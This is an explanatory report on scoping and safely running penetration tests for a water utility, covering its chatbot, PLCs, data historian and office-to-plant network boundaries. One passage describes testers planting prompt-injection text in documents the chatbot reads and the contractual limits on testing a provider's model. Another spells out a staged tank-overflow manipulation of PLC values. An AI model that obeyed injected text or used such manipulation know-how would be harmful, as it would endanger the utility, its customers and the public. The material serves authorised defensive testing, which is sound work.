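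Clone Systems sells AI penetration tests, and its article ends by inviting the reader to buy one. The company does not say how many clients it asked, what kind of organisations they were or how many had any AI to test. The reasons it reports are more convincing than the frequency, because they match the way people write scopes and a firm that sits in scoping meetings is in a good position to hear them. Schellman, another testing firm that had a service to sell, reported a different experience. Its *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) addresses companies whose customers were starting to ask for AI-specific tests. The two accounts are compatible, because a software company whose customers demand a test report has a reason to list its AI that a utility with a staff chatbot lacks.

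Few independent figures come close to showing how common the omission is. Clone Systems cites a Cisco report in which 83% of organisations planned to deploy AI agents and only 29% felt ready to do so securely. Cisco also sells security products, and an organisation that feels unready may still have tested its systems. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 19% of respondents used AI in four or more operational areas, which include predictive maintenance and process optimisation. That gives some idea of how many industrial organisations have a lot of AI to test, but it excludes those with one model in one plant, like the utility here.

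So the share of organisations that leave AI out of their tests is unknown. An organisation can easily check this for itself by searching last year's scope for the name of its chatbot.

### Starting from losses

A scope based on an asset list leaves out any system missing from the list. It is better to start with the losses the utility most wants to prevent and work back to the systems that could cause them. Schellman suggests asking "What's the worst that could happen" with the client's own use of AI, then having the testers try to simulate it. The same question works equally well for industrial equipment such as pumps.

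Suppose the loss is an overflowing tank. The tank overflows if a pump runs too long, which happens if the PLC has the wrong set point. An operator can change the set point on the screen, an engineer can change it from a workstation, and the supplier may be able to change it through a remote connection. The operator takes advice from the model, which uses past levels from the historian. So anyone who can write to the historian might be able to influence the pump. The scope should therefore include the historian and the accounts that can write to it, even though the historian looked like a harmless store of old measurements on the asset list.

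| Loss to prevent | Systems that could cause it | Which of these the 93% test misses |
|---|---|---|
| A tank overflows or a district loses pressure | PLCs, pump model, historian, office computers with a path to the plant | PLCs, pump model, historian |
| Staff skip maintenance on a failing pump | Chatbot that answers from altered manuals | Chatbot |
| Customers' data leaks | Web applications, office computers, chatbot if it can search customer records | Chatbot |
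| A thief diverts customers' payments | Payment application, office computers | None |

The conventional scope covers the last row well, since that is the kind of loss it was developed around. It covers the first row worst, and that loss is probably the most serious for a water utility.

Practitioners have published long lists of scoping questions for AI. Devansh, in *AI pentest scoping playbook*, has dozens, covering the model, its data, its tools and the law, and says that a client who can't answer all of them is not ready to write a scope. This is too strict. A utility that rents a chatbot can't find out exactly how the provider chose the training data, and it would be silly to delay the test until it could. It can write "unknown, ask the provider" and carry on. His demand for a scope of 10 to 20 pages is also excessive for one chatbot. But his questions about documents and tools are good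 ones, as are several from Clone Systems. A shorter list, which draws on both and also covers the plant, would be:

1. Which losses would do the most harm to the public, the staff or the business?
2. Which systems could cause each loss, either directly or by misleading the person in charge?
3. Where does each of those systems get its data and instructions, and who can change them?
4. Who can connect to it from outside, including suppliers and contractors?
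5. Which products that we already own have gained AI features since the last test?
6. What can each AI system read, what can it do, and whose credentials does it use?
7. Which AI tools do staff use that nobody approved?
8. Why is each excluded system excluded, who decided, and what other check will it get?

The answers depend on who attends the scoping meeting. A security manager can answer the sixth question but may not know the answer to the second. Scarfone and colleagues advise bringing in a specialist for control systems, and including them in the planning where possible, because an ordinary tester may be unable to test these systems safely or adequately. Organisations don't always include people who know the plant. According to Zorz, leaders in the 2026 SANS survey said that OT discussion exercises required enterprise IT security staff in 83% of cases, but plant managers and frontline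 engineers and operators in only 58%. Those exercises were incident rehearsals, but the same people are probably absent from scoping meetings too.

For the seventh question, the utility should check expense claims and which AI services its network connects to, and then ask the staff. Staff will answer more honestly if the utility promises beforehand that nobody will be punished.

One fair objection to starting from losses is that people list only the losses they can imagine. A utility that has never thought about its chatbot leaking customer records will not identify the chatbot by working back from its list of losses. It should therefore keep its asset list and compare it with the systems listed under each loss. If a system is on the asset list but under no loss, somebody should explain why it is harmless. If a system is under a loss but not on the asset list, the asset list is incomplete.

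The second objection is cost. Adding 43 assets to the scope does not extend a ten-day testing budget, and a thin test of everything could be worse than a thorough test of the web applications. But the testers can attack a sample of each standard set-up among the 600 office computers and spend the days they save on the historian and the chatbot. The PLCs will need a different method and probably a separate budget. If there is no money for them this year, the scope should list them as untested, so that the board knows about the risk and can decide whether to accept it.

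### Who must authorise the test

A signature from the head of IT is enough for the office computers if the utility owns them and senior management has agreed, but not for most of the other systems. Scarfone and colleagues say that when a third party owns part of an organisation's network, it usually has to consent in writing as well, and that systems shared by several organisations raise a similar issue. They recommend involving lawyers in any intrusive test. They also suggest a one- or two-page memo that lists the systems the testers may touch and a person to call. It would be useful at a pumping station, where testers could show it to anyone who challenges them.

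The plant manager and whoever is responsible for the safety of the process should both sign off on testing the PLCs. The head of IT may be more senior than either but may not know which pumps the town can do without at a given time. If the equipment is under warranty or a support contract, the utility should ask the supplier in writing what testing the contract allows. A supplier that refuses may still agree to a test on a spare unit or show evidence of its own testing. The historian needs signatures from both the plant and the office, because the plant writes data to it, the office reads that data, and each may assume that the other has approved the test.

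If the contract requires the host's permission to test a hosted service, PCI SSC's guidance says to get it before the test begins. The guidance also allows testers to leave the host's own infrastructure, and the portals customers use to manage it, out of scope. The host should test the portals itself and give its customers the evidence.

The same division works fairly well for a hosted language model. Schellman explains that an established provider secures its own network and the interface customers use to reach the model, while the customer must still protect its access keys, handle the model's output safely and keep logs. The utility can normally authorise an attack on its own side, including the documents the chatbot reads, the instructions it runs under and the tools it can use. Trying to extract the model or overload the provider's servers is an attack on the provider.

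Prompt injection falls between the two. The tester puts the hostile text in the utility's documents, but the provider's model processes it, and the provider's terms may restrict attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Scarfone and colleagues warned in 2008 that a penetration test across somebody else's network can look like a real attack to the people monitoring it, and may break the network owner's rules. A model provider could likewise mistake the test for an attack and suspend the utility's account partway through. The client should read the terms, tell the provider which account the testers will use and agree on limits to the number of requests. If the provider refuses, the testers can still check what a model manipulated by prompt injection could do with the chatbot's tools and permissions. The report should then state that they did not test whether the injection itself would work.

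The planner's free chatbot is a harder problem, because the utility has no contract with the company that runs it. The account belongs to the planner, and the utility has no right to let testers attack it. Once the utility finds out about the chatbot, it can either block it or move the work to a service that it has a contract for, and test that.

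## Testing industrial equipment without disrupting it

A test with signed authorisation is lawful, but it can still disrupt a running plant. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a short report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes three accidents. In one, somebody ran a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address in a range and records which ones reply, on a live network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm, whose controller was on standby, started moving and swung about 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of its reach.

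At a chip factory, a ping sweep meant only to list the machines on the network froze a production control system, and $50,000 worth of silicon wafers were lost. Consultants hired to test a gas utility's office network carelessly strayed into a part directly connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Even a ping sweep, about the mildest thing a penetration tester does, may disrupt control equipment, although office computers handle it without trouble. According to Duggan, this equipment stays in service so long that its processors are generations behind current ones, and a burst of requests can overload them. The networks are often old and slow too, so test traffic can crowd out the messages that the process depends on.

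The network code in these devices is also fragile. A PLC in a waterworks may receive the same few kinds of message from the same operator screen for ten years. If its code mishandles any other kind, the fault goes unnoticed until a scanner sends one.

Heavy network traffic can cause the same failure outside a test. In 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant had to shut down a reactor by hand after PLCs stopped responding and two water pumps failed. Stouffer and colleagues report that the devices later crashed in tests whenever they were exposed to excessive network traffic. The plant had a redundant pair of PLCs, but both were on the same network.

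### Is the equipment still this fragile?

There is less evidence than the confident warnings suggest. Stouffer and colleagues describe all three accidents in their 2023 guide, but their source is Duggan, who gives no dates or company names. Duggan also expected that testing methods might need to change as plants replaced their older systems, and twenty-one years later many plants have replaced some of them.

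Rashid, Gardiner and Evans (2026), in *Building an Open Source Operational Technology Pentesting Platform*, still warn that unrestricted network scans "can and do interfere with legacy devices". *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026) gives much the same causes as Duggan: older grid devices run minimal network code on weak processors, and aggressive polling overloads them. Neither work measures how often scanning disrupts devices. The second also proposes a passive monitoring system, so its argument depends on scanning being dangerous.

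The best evidence that industrial equipment can be scanned without disrupting it comes from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), which tested a commercial scanner called runZero on an imitation power network with a control centre, a substation and a solar plant. NREL's *Critical Energy Cybersecurity Accelerator* reports that the scanner sent requests to devices that used several industrial protocols without disrupting them, and learned more about them than passive discovery did. According to Utility Dive, a trade news site, the scanner also found every device with an IP address in the test network.

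NREL cautions that the results do not apply everywhere. runZero's makers designed it to avoid disturbing operations, but some tools that testers use on office systems were not designed that way. Laboratory staff also know what equipment they have, while a waterworks may have a controller that nobody has touched in many years.

Some scans break some OT devices, and the owner can find out which by running the intended scan on a spare of the same model with the same software version. Until somebody has done that, the owner should assume the device is fragile.

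### Finding devices and flaws without scanning

Duggan divides the discovery part of a test into three steps and offers safer substitutes for each, none of which sends test traffic to a live system.

The tester first has to find the devices. The tester can read the tables in the network switches instead of running a ping sweep, because these tables record the hardware address of whatever is connected to each port. Router settings show which networks exist and how they connect. The tester can also listen to traffic already on the network, or walk round the plant and follow the cables. Following cables is slow, but it is the only one of these methods that reliably finds a controller on a serial line, which a ping sweep would also miss.

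Next, the tester finds out which services each device offers. On an office network, the tester would use a port scan, which tries to connect to the numbered ports where programs wait for connections. On a control network, someone can instead log in to the machine and run a command such as netstat, which lists the open ports without probing them over the network. This works well on an operator's workstation, but many PLCs have no such command. For those, Duggan suggests scanning a duplicate or a development system.

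The last step is to look for known flaws in those services. A vulnerability scanner does this by sending many test messages. To avoid sending these to live equipment, the tester can read each program's version number on the machine itself and look it up in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, or run the scanner on a duplicate of the machine.

Duggan writes that these methods gather "most, if not all, of the same information". That is probably right for discovery, with a few gaps. A switch's address table drops a device that has been silent for a while, and passive listening doesn't detect it either. A version lookup finds only published flaws. The larger limitation is that the substitutions stop before the attack stage, so they do not show whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in this plant or what that would do to the pump.

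Whatever method the testers use, Duggan wants the plant's operators to know that a test is going on and be ready to deal with problems. If people can run the process by hand, someone able to do so must be present. For the waterworks, this might be an operator at the pumping station who can stop the pump at its own switch.

### Replicas, outages and checkpoints

Stouffer and colleagues suggest using a replicated, virtual or simulated system for the attack stage. If the testers need the actual equipment, the plant may have to take it offline first, preferably during a planned outage. Stouffer and colleagues recommend a risk analysis to choose between the live system, an offline replica and a laboratory system, and they want OT staff and an operator on the assessment team.

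They also advise extra care when testing other networks, so that the test does not spread into the plant, as it did at the gas utility. A written exclusion may not be enough, because the utility's consultants may not have known where the office network ended. It is safer if the plant firewall also blocks the testers' machines, unless they are testing the connection itself.

Testing during an outage avoids endangering the process, but the equipment still has to restart afterwards. Stouffer and colleagues describe a NASA engineering oven that stopped running when its controlling computer rebooted after a security patch. This led to a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours. This happened during maintenance, but a penetration tester can also easily cause a reboot, and fixes recommended in the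 test report usually require one. The outage plan should include time to restore settings from a backup and check the alarms before the process restarts.

For live systems, Rashid and colleagues recommend checkpoints. The client and the testers agree in advance how far the test may go, and at each checkpoint the testers stop and ask before continuing. At the waterworks, the checkpoints might be:

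1. The testers have logged in to the data historian.
2. They have reached the engineering workstation.
3. They can open a connection to the PLC, but have sent it no commands.

The testers would stop for good at the third checkpoint. Rashid and colleagues argue that reaching a key device is often enough evidence, and that manipulating it "serves no real purpose" and may disrupt production. If the client wants to see the effect, the testers can show it on a test set-up.

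This is good advice for a live plant, but someone still has to do the work on the test set-up. A manager can easily dismiss a finding that the testers reached the PLC, since the PLC might reject an attacker's command or a mechanical float switch might stop the pump anyway. If the budget covers only the live part, the report won't establish whether an attacker could disrupt the water supply, which is what matters most to the people who drink the water.

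### What each method can find

*Cyber Security Assessments of Industrial Control Systems* (2011), a guide from the UK government's infrastructure protection body, CPNI, compares several ways of assessing control systems. It is based on the testing experience of Idaho National Laboratory in the United States. Its technical details are old, but most of the trade-offs still apply because they come from the difference between a running plant and an idle one. The table draws on the guide and on the methods above.

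| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document and settings review | Firewall rules, unnecessary services, inaccurate diagrams | Unpublished flaws, connections nobody recorded | Almost none |
| Passive listening | Which devices communicate, with what and in which protocol | Silent devices, flaws that appear only under attack | Very low |
| Replica or spare device | Crashes, missing password checks, working exploits | The plant's own traffic, remote connections and staff | Damage to the replica |
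| Test during an outage | Exploits on the actual devices with their actual settings | Behaviour while the process is running | A late or faulty restart |
| Limited live test | Whether a path works today and whether anyone notices | Everything beyond the agreed stopping point | A stopped or unsafe process |

CPNI expects little or no assurance from reading technical documents, which are out of date or missing at many plants, but a high level from checking the configuration of the actual equipment. A diagram shows what an engineer intended, which may differ from what the firewall's rules let through. "High" is still generous for a method that never attacks anything. Checking the configuration can give high confidence about the settings, but it won't reveal an undiscovered mistake in the PLC's network code.

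A replica allows the deepest testing. CPNI notes that a laboratory researcher can spend several weeks on a single line of attack, while a whole site visit may last only a few weeks. Some techniques belong only in a laboratory, such as fuzzing, which sends a program large amounts of malformed data to try to crash it.

The owner may not be able to do much with the result, because only the supplier can correct the PLC's code. CPNI therefore suggests getting the supplier to sign an agreement before the test that lets the owner tell the product's other users about any flaw the supplier does not fix within 90 days. A small waterworks has little power to demand this alone, but utilities that use the same controller could ask together and share the cost of the test.

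Cost is the usual objection to a replica, and most owners cannot afford a complete copy of a plant. Testing a single spare PLC with nothing connected to its outputs costs much less and will show whether the device authenticates the sender of each command, but it will not show flaws that arise from exchanges with other equipment. CPNI warns against borrowing one device from a redundant pair, because the plant has no backup during the test and the device may not be returned in working order.

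Software can imitate much of the rest. In *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments*, Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar (2026) built a virtual company with an office network, a control network and a simulated factory, largely from open-source parts. They also reviewed earlier research testbeds, which ranged from miniature factories with real PLCs to power-grid simulators too expensive for most others to copy. Most of these testbeds covered only the industrial side and a single kind of attack, leaving out the office network through which many intruders enter. A client told that a product was tested "on a testbed" therefore has reason to ask what the testbed contained.

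A virtual PLC runs the control program on a modern processor and often with different network code, so it may keep running through a scan that would stop the actual device. Testers can use it to study what a false set point does to a tank, but they can't rely on it to show whether a ping sweep is safe for the actual device.

CPNI recommends finding flaws in the laboratory, then visiting the site to check, mostly passively, whether an attacker could reach them there. It says that "complete coverage" comes from combining a laboratory assessment, a site assessment and a penetration test of the routes in. This contradicts the guide's earlier warning that hidden vulnerabilities may remain even after a clean report. But the order is sensible, because the riskiest work happens in the laboratory, where it can do the least harm.

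### Gaps in the testers' tools

Testers of office networks can download Kali Linux, a free operating system with hundreds of attack tools installed. Rashid and colleagues, who work for the training and security company Hacktonics, found no well-maintained equivalent for OT. One earlier attempt had not been updated since 2017 and another since 2022. OT testers typically assembled their own collections of tools. The company therefore built LINICS, a free system with tools for six industrial protocols, including Modbus.

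They then mapped the tools in LINICS to MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against industrial control systems, grouped by what the attacker is trying to achieve. Two groups were well covered: Discovery (finding out what is on the network) and Collection (gathering data from it). Coverage was weaker in four others:

- Execution, or running the attacker's own code or commands
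- Persistence, or keeping access after a restart or a password change
- Evasion, or avoiding detection
- Command and Control, or sending orders to devices the attacker has taken over

The limited coverage in these four came mainly from Metasploit, the general attack collection, and some industrial modules for it. There were no OT-specific tools for Lateral Movement, which means getting from one device to the next. Rashid and colleagues also found few readily available tools for investigating industrial devices after an attack.

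These gaps affect coverage because testers tend to test what their tools can handle. With this collection, a tester could produce a long, accurate list of a plant's devices but little evidence of what an intruder could do after taking over one of them. The client might well take the long list as a sign of a thorough test.

The mapping covers one free collection of tools, so it does not show what commercial firms or governments have. Hacktonics also plans to fill the gaps itself and sells training based on LINICS. A tool in a group does not cover every technique in that group, so even the well-covered groups may have gaps. Far more capable tools for attacking industrial plants do exist. Stouffer and colleagues describe Industroyer, malware built to attack power grids, which cut electricity to customers of a substation near Kyiv for about an hour in 2016. A client can ask a testing firm which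 of the ATT&CK groups it can test on industrial equipment, and with what tools.

### Testing what happens to the process

Even with excellent tools, a tester may show only that a PLC accepts a false command. The plant might still be safe if an alarm sounds and an operator steps in. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, study whether that intervention would work. They look for manipulations that the plant detects correctly but too late, when the planned response can no longer prevent the harm or would itself cause a new hazard. They call these too-late-to-recover vulnerabilities.

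One example is a water tank that holds 100 units and normally contains 80. The PLC begins to correct the level somewhere between 82 and 85, and an alarm sounds at 90. The attacker can change some of the values the PLC works with, but cannot alter its program, the alarm or the recovery procedure. While the level is between 80 and 84, the attacker slows the drainage pump to 70% of its maximum. Between 84 and 88, the attacker opens the inlet valve to 80% and slows the pump to 50%. From 88, the attacker opens the valve fully and turns off the pump. Each command is within the plant's permitted limits.

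The control system checks the level at intervals, so the water keeps rising for a moment after it passes 90. By the time the response starts, the level is 96. The system has now locked the attacker out, and the operator correctly closes the inlet valve. But the valve takes about 3 seconds to close, and the level is rising by about 1.5 units a second:

96 + (3 × 1.5) = 100.5

The tank overflows even though the alarm works and the operator makes no mistake. A tester checking only whether the plant detects an attack would record a success.

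The RISK software needs the PLC program, the alarm rules, the written recovery procedures and logs of normal operation. It uses these to work out how far the process is from its limits, how fast it can reach them, and how fast the recovery actions restore the margin. A language model, GPT-4, then proposes which values an attacker could change, when and by how much. The software rejects proposals outside the permitted limits and runs the rest on a virtual PLC. Abbas and colleagues confirmed the results on test systems with real PLCs.

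The three systems were a chemical plant, a water treatment plant and a miniature factory in which two robots share a kiln. The factory was physical, while the two plants combined real PLCs with simulated processes. Abbas and colleagues ran the scenarios with the original settings, then again with stronger ones, which included earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment could change and more gradual recovery steps.

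| Test system | Scenarios | Too late to recover, original settings | Too late to recover, stronger settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature factory | 188 | 137 | 38 |
| Chemical plant | 171 | 132 | 39 |
| Water treatment | 158 | 123 | 34 |
| Total | 517 | 392 (76%) | 111 (21%) |

The 76% is how often a tool designed to find such scenarios found one, not the chance that an attack on a plant would succeed. The tested systems lacked the independent safety equipment that shuts down many real plants in an emergency. An automated program also carried out the recovery steps, and a person might have improvised something better, but would rarely have had much time. In the water system, half of the successful scenarios left seven seconds or less after detection.

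The improvement from stronger settings is encouraging because none of those changes requires a new PLC, but it is probably overstated. The researchers replayed attacks designed for the old settings, and an attacker who knew the new settings would design different attacks.

Two earlier attack generators, AttackLLM and GENICS, produced too-late scenarios only 7% and 8% of the time on the same systems, but this is a weak comparison because neither tool was designed to find them. A more useful comparison is with RISK itself when its language model had only the goal, without the model of the plant's rules or the patterns from its logs. The rate then fell from 76% to 14%. Most of RISK's success therefore came from knowledge of the plant, which a client withholds by giving testers only a list of network addresses.

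Better detection did not solve the problem either. Abbas and colleagues replayed the 392 scenarios with two research detectors added, SAIN and one based on the physics of the process. SAIN raised the alarm early enough in 28% of the scenarios and the physics-based detector in 20%.

They also studied the steam boiler of a working fertiliser plant without sending it a single command. The plant supplied the boiler's PLC program, its procedures and 12 days of logs, and the analysis ran entirely on a simulator. RISK found that an attacker could gradually raise the burner from 60% to 80%, then start closing the feedwater valve as the water level approached the alarm. Even the correct response to the alarm could not stop the level from falling to the point where the protection system shuts the boiler down. The result would be an unplanned stoppage, not an explosion, because the safety equipment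 worked. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem was relevant, and the plant changed its guidance to have operators step in earlier and check that the valve was responding.

This is strong evidence that a test can produce a useful industrial finding at no risk to production. But the finding depends on an accurate simulator, and RISK cannot analyse purely mechanical protection or a controller whose supplier hides the logic. It also assumes that the attacker can already write to the PLC, which somebody still has to test.

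A waterworks without such software can do a simple version on paper. In the tank example, the water rises the 10 units from the alarm to the brim in about 6.7 seconds at 1.5 units a second. The valve takes 3 seconds to close, which leaves less than 4 seconds for the system to register the alarm and someone to react. An engineer who knows the valve can calculate this for every tank on the site in an afternoon. The calculation fits well into the discussion exercises that Stouffer and colleagues suggest to spare live equipment.

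### Attackers will not wait for an outage

Some security specialists object that this caution mainly helps attackers, who will scan a live PLC whenever they like. Attackers had reached PLCs at American water systems by August 2026. *MARS* (2026), a study of tampering with PLC data, cites a US National Security Agency warning from that month about an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers.

CPNI replies that a hacker does pose the same risk, but there are safer ways to find the weaknesses. This is mostly right. The objection shows that a flaw in the PLC matters, but the same flaw exists in the spare PLC on the bench, where a crash wouldn't affect the plant. A reckless live test is also certain to expose the plant to the danger, while an attack may not happen in any given year.

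The objection is stronger for things that exist only in the running plant. A replica won't include the modem that a contractor forgot to remove, and a simulator can't show whether the night operator will notice an alarm among forty others. These things stay unknown if nobody ever tests the live site.

Clients can also use "too fragile to test" as a permanent excuse, copying the exclusion from one scope to the next. An owner who says that a PLC would not survive a ping sweep has described a serious vulnerability, because a faulty device or a misconfigured laptop could send as much traffic by accident. Testers should report this as a finding and recommend isolating or replacing the PLC, even if they never touched it.

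A limited live test is reasonable under fairly strict conditions. The testers should already have run the same scan on an identical spare without trouble. They should test one device at a time, at a quiet hour, with an operator ready to take manual control and an agreed stopping point. They should test equipment dedicated to shutting the process down safely only on a bench or during an outage.

Owners of new plants have a better option, which is to test before the system is fully commissioned. CPNI notes that the usual limits on site testing may not apply at that stage, when the actual PLCs, firewalls and remote connections are in place but not yet in service. An owner can require this penetration test in the purchase contract, so that it takes place while the supplier still has a financial incentive to cooperate.

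## Testing the connections between office and industrial networks

Suppose a waterworks buys two good tests in the same year. The office testers take over an administrator's account and find the firewall that leads to the plant, but stop there because their rules of engagement forbid them to go further. A month later, an engineer at the pumping station lets an OT specialist plug directly into the plant's network, behind the firewall. Both reports are accurate, but neither test checked whether an attacker using the administrator's account could get through the firewall and reach the pumps.

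Budgets encourage this split. The IT department pays for the first test and the plant manager for the second, and each can assume that the other's testers looked at the firewall between the two networks. In Christopher's 2025 SANS survey, more than 60% of respondents reported no penetration testing at level 3.5, the usual label for the buffer zone between plant and office. The question was about the OT security programme, so respondents may not have counted an office test that reached the buffer zone.

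In a boundary test, testers check whether someone who controls an office computer or a contractor's login could send a command to a controller. The client can give the testers an office computer to start from. This saves days of work, and the conventional test already covers how an attacker would gain control of one.

### What to test

Firewall rules are a good place to start because testers can study them without sending any traffic. Rules that are sensible individually can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one rule lets office computers query the data historian, and another lets the historian collect readings from the PLC over Modbus. No rule lets an office computer reach the PLC directly, but anyone who takes over the historian can use its connection to the PLC. A simple firewall that checks only addresses and port numbers can't distinguish a message that reads the water level from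 one that changes the set point.

Testers can draw each permitted connection as an arrow and look for chains of arrows that lead from the office to a controller. One way to break such a chain is to put the historian in the buffer zone and have the plant send readings out to it, so that the historian never needs to open a connection into the plant.

Remote access goes through the firewall by design. SANS recommends sending every remote connection through a single gateway, checking the identity of the device and the user, recording sessions, and requiring explicit approval for privileged actions. Testers can check these controls with a contractor's test account. They should also check whether an account meant for servicing one pump gives access to the rest of the plant. Christopher found that no more than 13% of respondents had fully implemented session recording, real-time approval or controls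 that recognise industrial devices and protocols. The most common obstacle to securing remote access was a shortage of staff, time or money (60%), followed by old equipment that did not work with the controls (46%).

Shared logins weaken even a well-configured firewall. If the plant's computers check passwords against the office's user directory, an attacker who controls the directory can log in to the plant as an engineer, and the firewall will treat the connection as normal. Testers need to be careful when guessing passwords, because a few wrong guesses may lock an operator out in the middle of a shift.

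An engineering laptop can bypass the firewall because an engineer may read email on it and later plug it into a PLC. The laptop probably also holds project files, which contain the PLC's program and settings. CISA first documented the theft of such files in a July 2026 update to an advisory on PLC attacks, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*.

A cloud link may look to the firewall's administrator like an outgoing connection that only carries readings to a supplier's dashboard, but the supplier may be able to send commands back along it. Only 17% of Christopher's respondents said they used no cloud services in either the plant or the office, and only 13% said they fully monitored the ones they had.

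Testers should also look for unexpected devices. Claroty's *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices* (2026) lists games consoles, entertainment devices and connected cars on industrial, hospital and commercial networks. These are well under 1% of the more than 45 million devices Claroty analysed, but a console or car may have its own wireless connection, which does not appear in any firewall rule.

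### Showing that a path exists without touching the process

The simplest safe target is a spare laptop. A plant engineer connects it on the plant side of the firewall, with an address in the same range as the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), and the testers try to reach it from the office. If a message reaches the laptop, the firewall would probably let the same message through to a PLC. The testers send nothing to the PLCs, so the test doesn't endanger fragile ones.

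This method can miss a path when a firewall rule permits traffic to only one address, such as a PLC's. The laptop cannot use that address while the PLC is running, because two devices with the same address would interfere with each other. The testers must either rely on reading the rule or wait for an outage, when an engineer can unplug the PLC and connect the laptop in its place.

| Connection | Safe evidence of a path | Where the testers stop |
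|---|---|---|
| Firewall rules | A message from the office arrives at the spare laptop | Before sending anything to a controller |
| Remote access | A contractor's test account reaches the engineering workstation | Before opening the control software |
| Shared logins | An office test account logs in to a spare plant computer | Before using an operator's account |
| Engineering laptops | A laptop on a bench holds project files or saved plant passwords | Before anyone reconnects it to the plant |
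| Data historian | The historian can open a connection to the spare laptop | Before writing any value |
| Cloud links | A test account displays a button that changes a set point | Before pressing it |

A tester who reaches the laptop has shown that the firewall would not have stopped an attacker. A bench test is needed to determine whether the PLC would then carry out a false command.

The test is also a chance to check whether the people who monitor the network detect intruders. The operators should know about the test, for safety, but the monitoring staff need not. If the testers spend a day moving from the office network to the historian and nobody raises an alarm, they should report that too.

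### What the SANS surveys found

The two most recent SANS surveys are among the few sources of figures on industrial incidents. Acronis was a sponsor of the 2025 survey, and Claroty was a sponsor of the 2026 survey. Both companies sell security products.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 330 | 696 |
| Had an OT incident in the past year | 22% | 34% |
| Incidents detected within 24 hours | Nearly half | 41% |
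| Incidents that disrupted operations (2025) or caused downtime (2026) | 40% | 72% |
| Incidents that affected safety | 8% | 13% |
| Most common types | Unauthorised external access (50%), malicious code (41%) | Shared IT/OT credentials (31%), ransomware (31%) |

The widely cited 50% figure for 2025 comes from a small group. If everyone answered the question, it represents 36 or 37 of about 73 organisations (22% of 330). Christopher writes that half of the incidents "began with external access", but the question asked what types of incident had occurred, and respondents could tick several. An organisation that ticked "unauthorized access (external actor)" may have had an intruder who came through the office, a supplier's remote connection or a modem. The figure is a good reason to test every way in, but it does not show how often attackers cross from the office network to the industrial one.

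The 2026 figure for shared credentials is more relevant, because a boundary test should find logins that work on both sides. The 2025 survey did not list shared credentials as an incident type, so the two surveys cannot show whether the problem is growing.

Muncaster calls the rise from 22% to 34% the biggest single-year increase in the survey's history. The new rate is about 1.5 times the old one, not 1.7 times as Zorz reports. The rise is too large to be due to chance alone, but SANS surveyed more than twice as many people in 2026, and a different mix of industries or countries could account for some of it. Organisations that get better at detecting intruders also report more of them.

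Christopher's comparison of regulated and unregulated sites gives some evidence on whether security rules work. In 2025, regulated sites had about as many incidents as unregulated ones, but roughly half the rate of financial losses and safety risks. They were also much more likely to have standard remote access controls. These controls might explain the difference, but only about six organisations reported a safety risk, so a couple of different answers could have changed the result.

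### Can the plant run with the connection cut?

An attack on the office network can stop a plant without reaching the industrial network. If ransomware spreads through the office, the sensible response may be to disconnect the plant. The plant then has to run without the services the office network provided, which might include the directory that checks operators' passwords.

SANS asked security leaders in 2026 whether their plants would keep running if the whole office network were compromised. All of them said yes, according to Zorz. While 38% expected to run indefinitely with the plant cut off from other networks, 62% expected to manage temporarily with manual controls. The practitioners in the main survey were much less confident. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know, which is worrying because they might have to run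 them that way. The leaders were a smaller sample and the two questions differed, so the gap may be narrower than it looks.

A boundary test can also check, at little extra cost, what happens when the plant loses its connection to the office. During a planned outage, or at a quiet hour with operators ready, staff unplug the connection for an agreed time and write down what stops working. This isn't really an attack, and an office testing firm is unlikely to suggest it, but for a waterworks the result may matter more than most flaws in the firewall.

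### What Forescout counted as isolated

Testing the boundary between office and industrial networks assumes that the two are separated. Forescout, which sells network security products, analysed 47,700 network segments, which are sections of a network whose devices can usually communicate with each other without going through a firewall. The average segment had 54 devices, according to *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026). Only 13% of the segments with any OT devices contained no other kinds of device. The data came from 209 organisations, according to a Japanese news article, *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク* (三村, 2026).

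Kovacs called these segments "fully isolated", but Forescout counted only the kinds of device in each segment, which doesn't establish isolation. A segment containing only PLCs would be in the 13% even if its firewall allowed connections from every computer in the office. A segment with a PLC and the Windows computer that operators use to control it is quite normal, but it might be outside the 13% if Forescout classed the computer as IT. The figure could therefore overstate or understate how many plants are exposed.

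More worryingly, nearly half of the segments with OT or medical devices also had both ordinary computers and connected devices such as cameras. Network cameras typically shared a segment with workstations and servers. In early 2025, the Akira ransomware group used a camera to bypass software that monitors computers for attacks. If an office workstation shares a segment with a PLC, there may be no firewall between them to test. Testers can find out whether the two share a segment by reading the network switch's address table, without sending any traffic.

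Separation appears to help. SANS writes that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in flat networks, which have few internal barriers, and that the same intrusions were slower and noisier in well-designed networks, but it gives no figures. CISO Community's *OT security matures but visibility lags behind* describes an industry survey in which a quarter of respondents said that both their IT and OT had been compromised, down from 60% in 2025. CISO Community takes this as a sign of better segmentation. That may be right, but the share of respondents reporting between one and nine intrusions rose from 47% to 71% over the same period. If organisations are now noticing many small intrusions they used to miss, the share of intrusions affecting both IT and OT would fall even if the firewalls were no better.

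### Intrusions that started in the office

In December 2015, attackers who had got into the office networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors used stolen logins and remote connections to operate the control systems, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. This is one of the best-documented crossings from office to industrial networks. US government investigators later interviewed staff at the companies and published an account.

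A boundary test could probably have found that path. This is an inference that nobody can check now, but a tester with an employee's stolen password would have tried the remote connections early on, and would not have needed to know anything about substations.

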